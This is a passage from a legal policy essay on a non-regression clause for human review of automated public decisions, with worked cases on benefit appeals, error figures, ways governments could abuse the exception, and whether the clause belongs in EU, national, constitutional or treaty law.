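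Restoring 96 minutes of review to each of 16,000 cases would take 16 reviewers. Governments will object, with some justification, that judges should not set staffing budgets. A court could instead declare the review inadequate and bar the agency from stopping anyone's payments until it has completed a proper one. The agency could then hire reviewers, fix the program so that fewer people complain, or bear the cost of the continued payments.

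A review that is far too short may already fail to count as human intervention under Article 22. But a court applying that standard considers only whether 12 minutes is enough. A non-regression clause would also cover a fall from 96 minutes to 40, even if 40 were still enough.

### The Commission's wording of Article 22

Suppose the clause had bound the EU legislature in November 2025, when the Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with a list of permitted cases. Under the proposal, the tenant would formally have kept the same protection, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it would have been harder to enforce in court.

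The outcome therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. A tenant could not show that the new wording was weaker until a court had interpreted it. If the Commission had to show that the wording was not weaker, it would probably have needed to add a sentence stating that people can rely on the article in court. With that sentence, the proposal would satisfy the non-regression clause, at least for public authorities, and the clause would have improved the reform without blocking it.

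The clause would mostly not cover the Commission's other change, which makes it easier to automate decisions needed for a contract, because a municipal landlord's refusal to sign a lease, for example, is often not an individual administrative decision. To cover such cases, a legislature would have to extend the clause to contracts with public bodies.

### Appeals heard by AI

Suppose the agency replaces its last two reviewers with a language model. The model reads the tenant's letter and payslips, detects that December's wages arrived in January, and restores the benefit within minutes. A reviewer with a long queue and 12 minutes per case might have taken weeks to reach the case and then missed the mistake.

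The clause would still prohibit this change, because the change removes human review and the exception covers only first decisions. If the clause compared overall protection, the agency would have a good argument for the change. Which result is better depends on what the review is for. If it is meant only to correct mistakes, the prohibition harms tenants. If it is also meant to ensure that somebody listens and answers for the decision, a more accurate model doesn't replace the review. Ponce Solé takes the second view and quotes the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and has described good administration as "being humane and human".

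The agency could get most of the benefits by offering the AI appeal alongside the human one. If the AI appeal settled 14,000 of the 16,000 cases to the tenants' satisfaction, the two reviewers would again have 96 minutes for each of the other 2,000, although those would probably be the difficult ones. This complies with the clause as long as tenants can go straight to a person. Having to spend a month on the AI appeal first would be a loss, because human review would come a month later than before.

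### Software that halves wrongful refusals

The hardest test for a non-regression clause is a reform that clearly helps people. Suppose a statute requires an official to decide every application for housing benefit. Each year 9,000 entitled people apply, and officials wrongly refuse 360 of them. New software would wrongly refuse 180, but parliament would have to let it make the first decision in place of an official.

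Without an exception, the clause would block the reform so that a human still made every refusal, and 180 more people a year would go without money for rent. A rule meant to protect applicants should not have that effect. Tahirí Moreno's complaint that legal scholars focus on the risks of AI and neglect its benefits would be justified here.

The exception lets the reform go ahead if independent tests confirm the figures and human review stays available. Say half of those wrongly refused ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see. The final numbers would be:

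| Procedure | Wrongful refusals at first | Left after review |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide, humans review | 360 | 216 |
| Software decides, humans review | 180 | 108 |
| Software decides, no review | 180 | 180 |

Software with human review is clearly the best of the three. But software without review also beats the old procedure, 180 to 216. A government could use these figures to argue for abolishing review too, and it would be right that, on accuracy alone, applicants were better off than under the old procedure. The requirement to keep human review therefore rests partly on reasons other than accuracy, such as giving people someone who answers for the decision.

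If officials examine only the proposed refusals, every applicant who would lose out still gets a human decision, so Parliament may not need the exception. The exception matters when examining the refusals alone takes too many officials.

### How a government could abuse the exception

An agency could most easily abuse the clause by making the human procedure worse before automating it. Suppose well-staffed officials wrongly refused 200 people a year, and the number rose to 360 only after the agency dismissed half the officials. Software that wrongly refused 180 would then appear to halve the errors, although it made only 20 fewer than the fully staffed office. The clause guards against this by using the best earlier performance as the reference, but this works only if records from the better years exist.

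An agency can also report fewer errors by changing what it counts. If the software wrongly refuses 180 people and closes another 150 valid applications as "incomplete", 330 people go without the benefit, but the official figure is still 180. The test should therefore count everyone who was entitled to the benefit and didn't get it, however the agency classified their case.

A lower total can also hide losses for some groups. Wrongful refusals might fall from 320 to 90 among people with regular wages but rise from 40 to 90 among people whose wages vary from month to month. The condition about identifiable groups would block that reform. But taken literally, it would block nearly all reforms, because a comparison of a hundred groups will turn up a few that look worse off by chance. The testers would have to name the groups in advance and require a difference too large to be a coincidence.

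Ministers could also redefine the remaining safeguard. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that the British power to define meaningful involvement might let a government waive restrictions where a human cannot practicably influence the technology. The systems people could control least would then face the fewest restrictions. If a minister could likewise declare a two-minute check to be a "timely review by a human", the clause would no longer guarantee a meaningful review. A court therefore has to be able to decide for itself whether a check meets that standard.

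### Where to put the clause

The choice of legal instrument determines whom the clause would bind and who could repeal it.

| Instrument | Whom it would bind | Who could repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | National parliaments and agencies, and the Commission when it makes detailed rules | The European Parliament and the Council, by majority, on a Commission proposal |
| National procedure act | Agencies and ministers | Parliament, by an ordinary majority |
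| Constitution | Parliament, ministers and agencies | Whatever majority the constitution requires for amendments |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | The parties together, or one state for itself by withdrawing |

A clause in an EU regulation would protect the tenant well against national politics, because EU regulations override national statutes. It would not protect anyone against the EU itself, whose legislature could repeal the clause in the same act that weakens Article 22. The EU's power to legislate on data protection also covers only personal data, so a clause based on that power could not protect a company denied a lorry permit by software. The negotiations on the data half of the Digital Omnibus would be an obvious opportunity to add such a clause.

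A clause in a national procedure act can forbid cuts that no legislature voted for, like the housing agency's cut from 10 reviewers to 2. It looks like the weakest choice because the next parliament can repeal it and a more specific statute, such as a social code, can override it. France's environmental rule has the same limit, since it binds the government's decrees but not later statutes. But an ordinary statute has room for the details about reviewer hours and test files, and parliament could correct it within months if the trigger of a quarter turned out to be too strict.

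Only a constitutional clause would stop parliament from weakening the protection later, but it would be hard to pass, as Greece's attempt shows. The provisions need approval in two successive parliaments, with at least 180 of the 300 votes in one of them. In July 2026, most of the governing party's provisions got between 158 and 161 votes, according to News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026). LiFO's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reports that none reached 180 in the second vote on 16 September, so they will need at least 180 votes in the next parliament. Mareta (2026), in *Greece is revising its constitution*, argues that the revision merely serves the governing party's programme. A sensible clause on human decisions could fail because it is part of a package that the opposition rejects for other reasons.

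Putting a clause in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would be harder still, because every member state would have to agree. WeMove's petition *For New Fundamental Rights in Europe* asks a constitutional convention to add that "Major decisions must be taken by a human being". That would set a minimum for major decisions, but governments could still reduce any protection above it.

A treaty would make repeal embarrassing, since a state would have to withdraw openly or persuade the other parties to change it. The tenant would gain less from a treaty. *Human Rights Protection in Algorithmic Society* notes that the Council of Europe's AI convention sets minimum standards without granting new individual rights, and people cannot rely on the EU–UK trade agreement in national courts. The Manchester Compact would not be legally binding if it takes the form of a G20 declaration.

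The procedure act therefore seems the best place to start, even though it offers the weakest formal protection. It would address the losses that are hardest to see, and a few years of published figures would show whether the exception is too loose or too strict before anyone writes it into a constitution.
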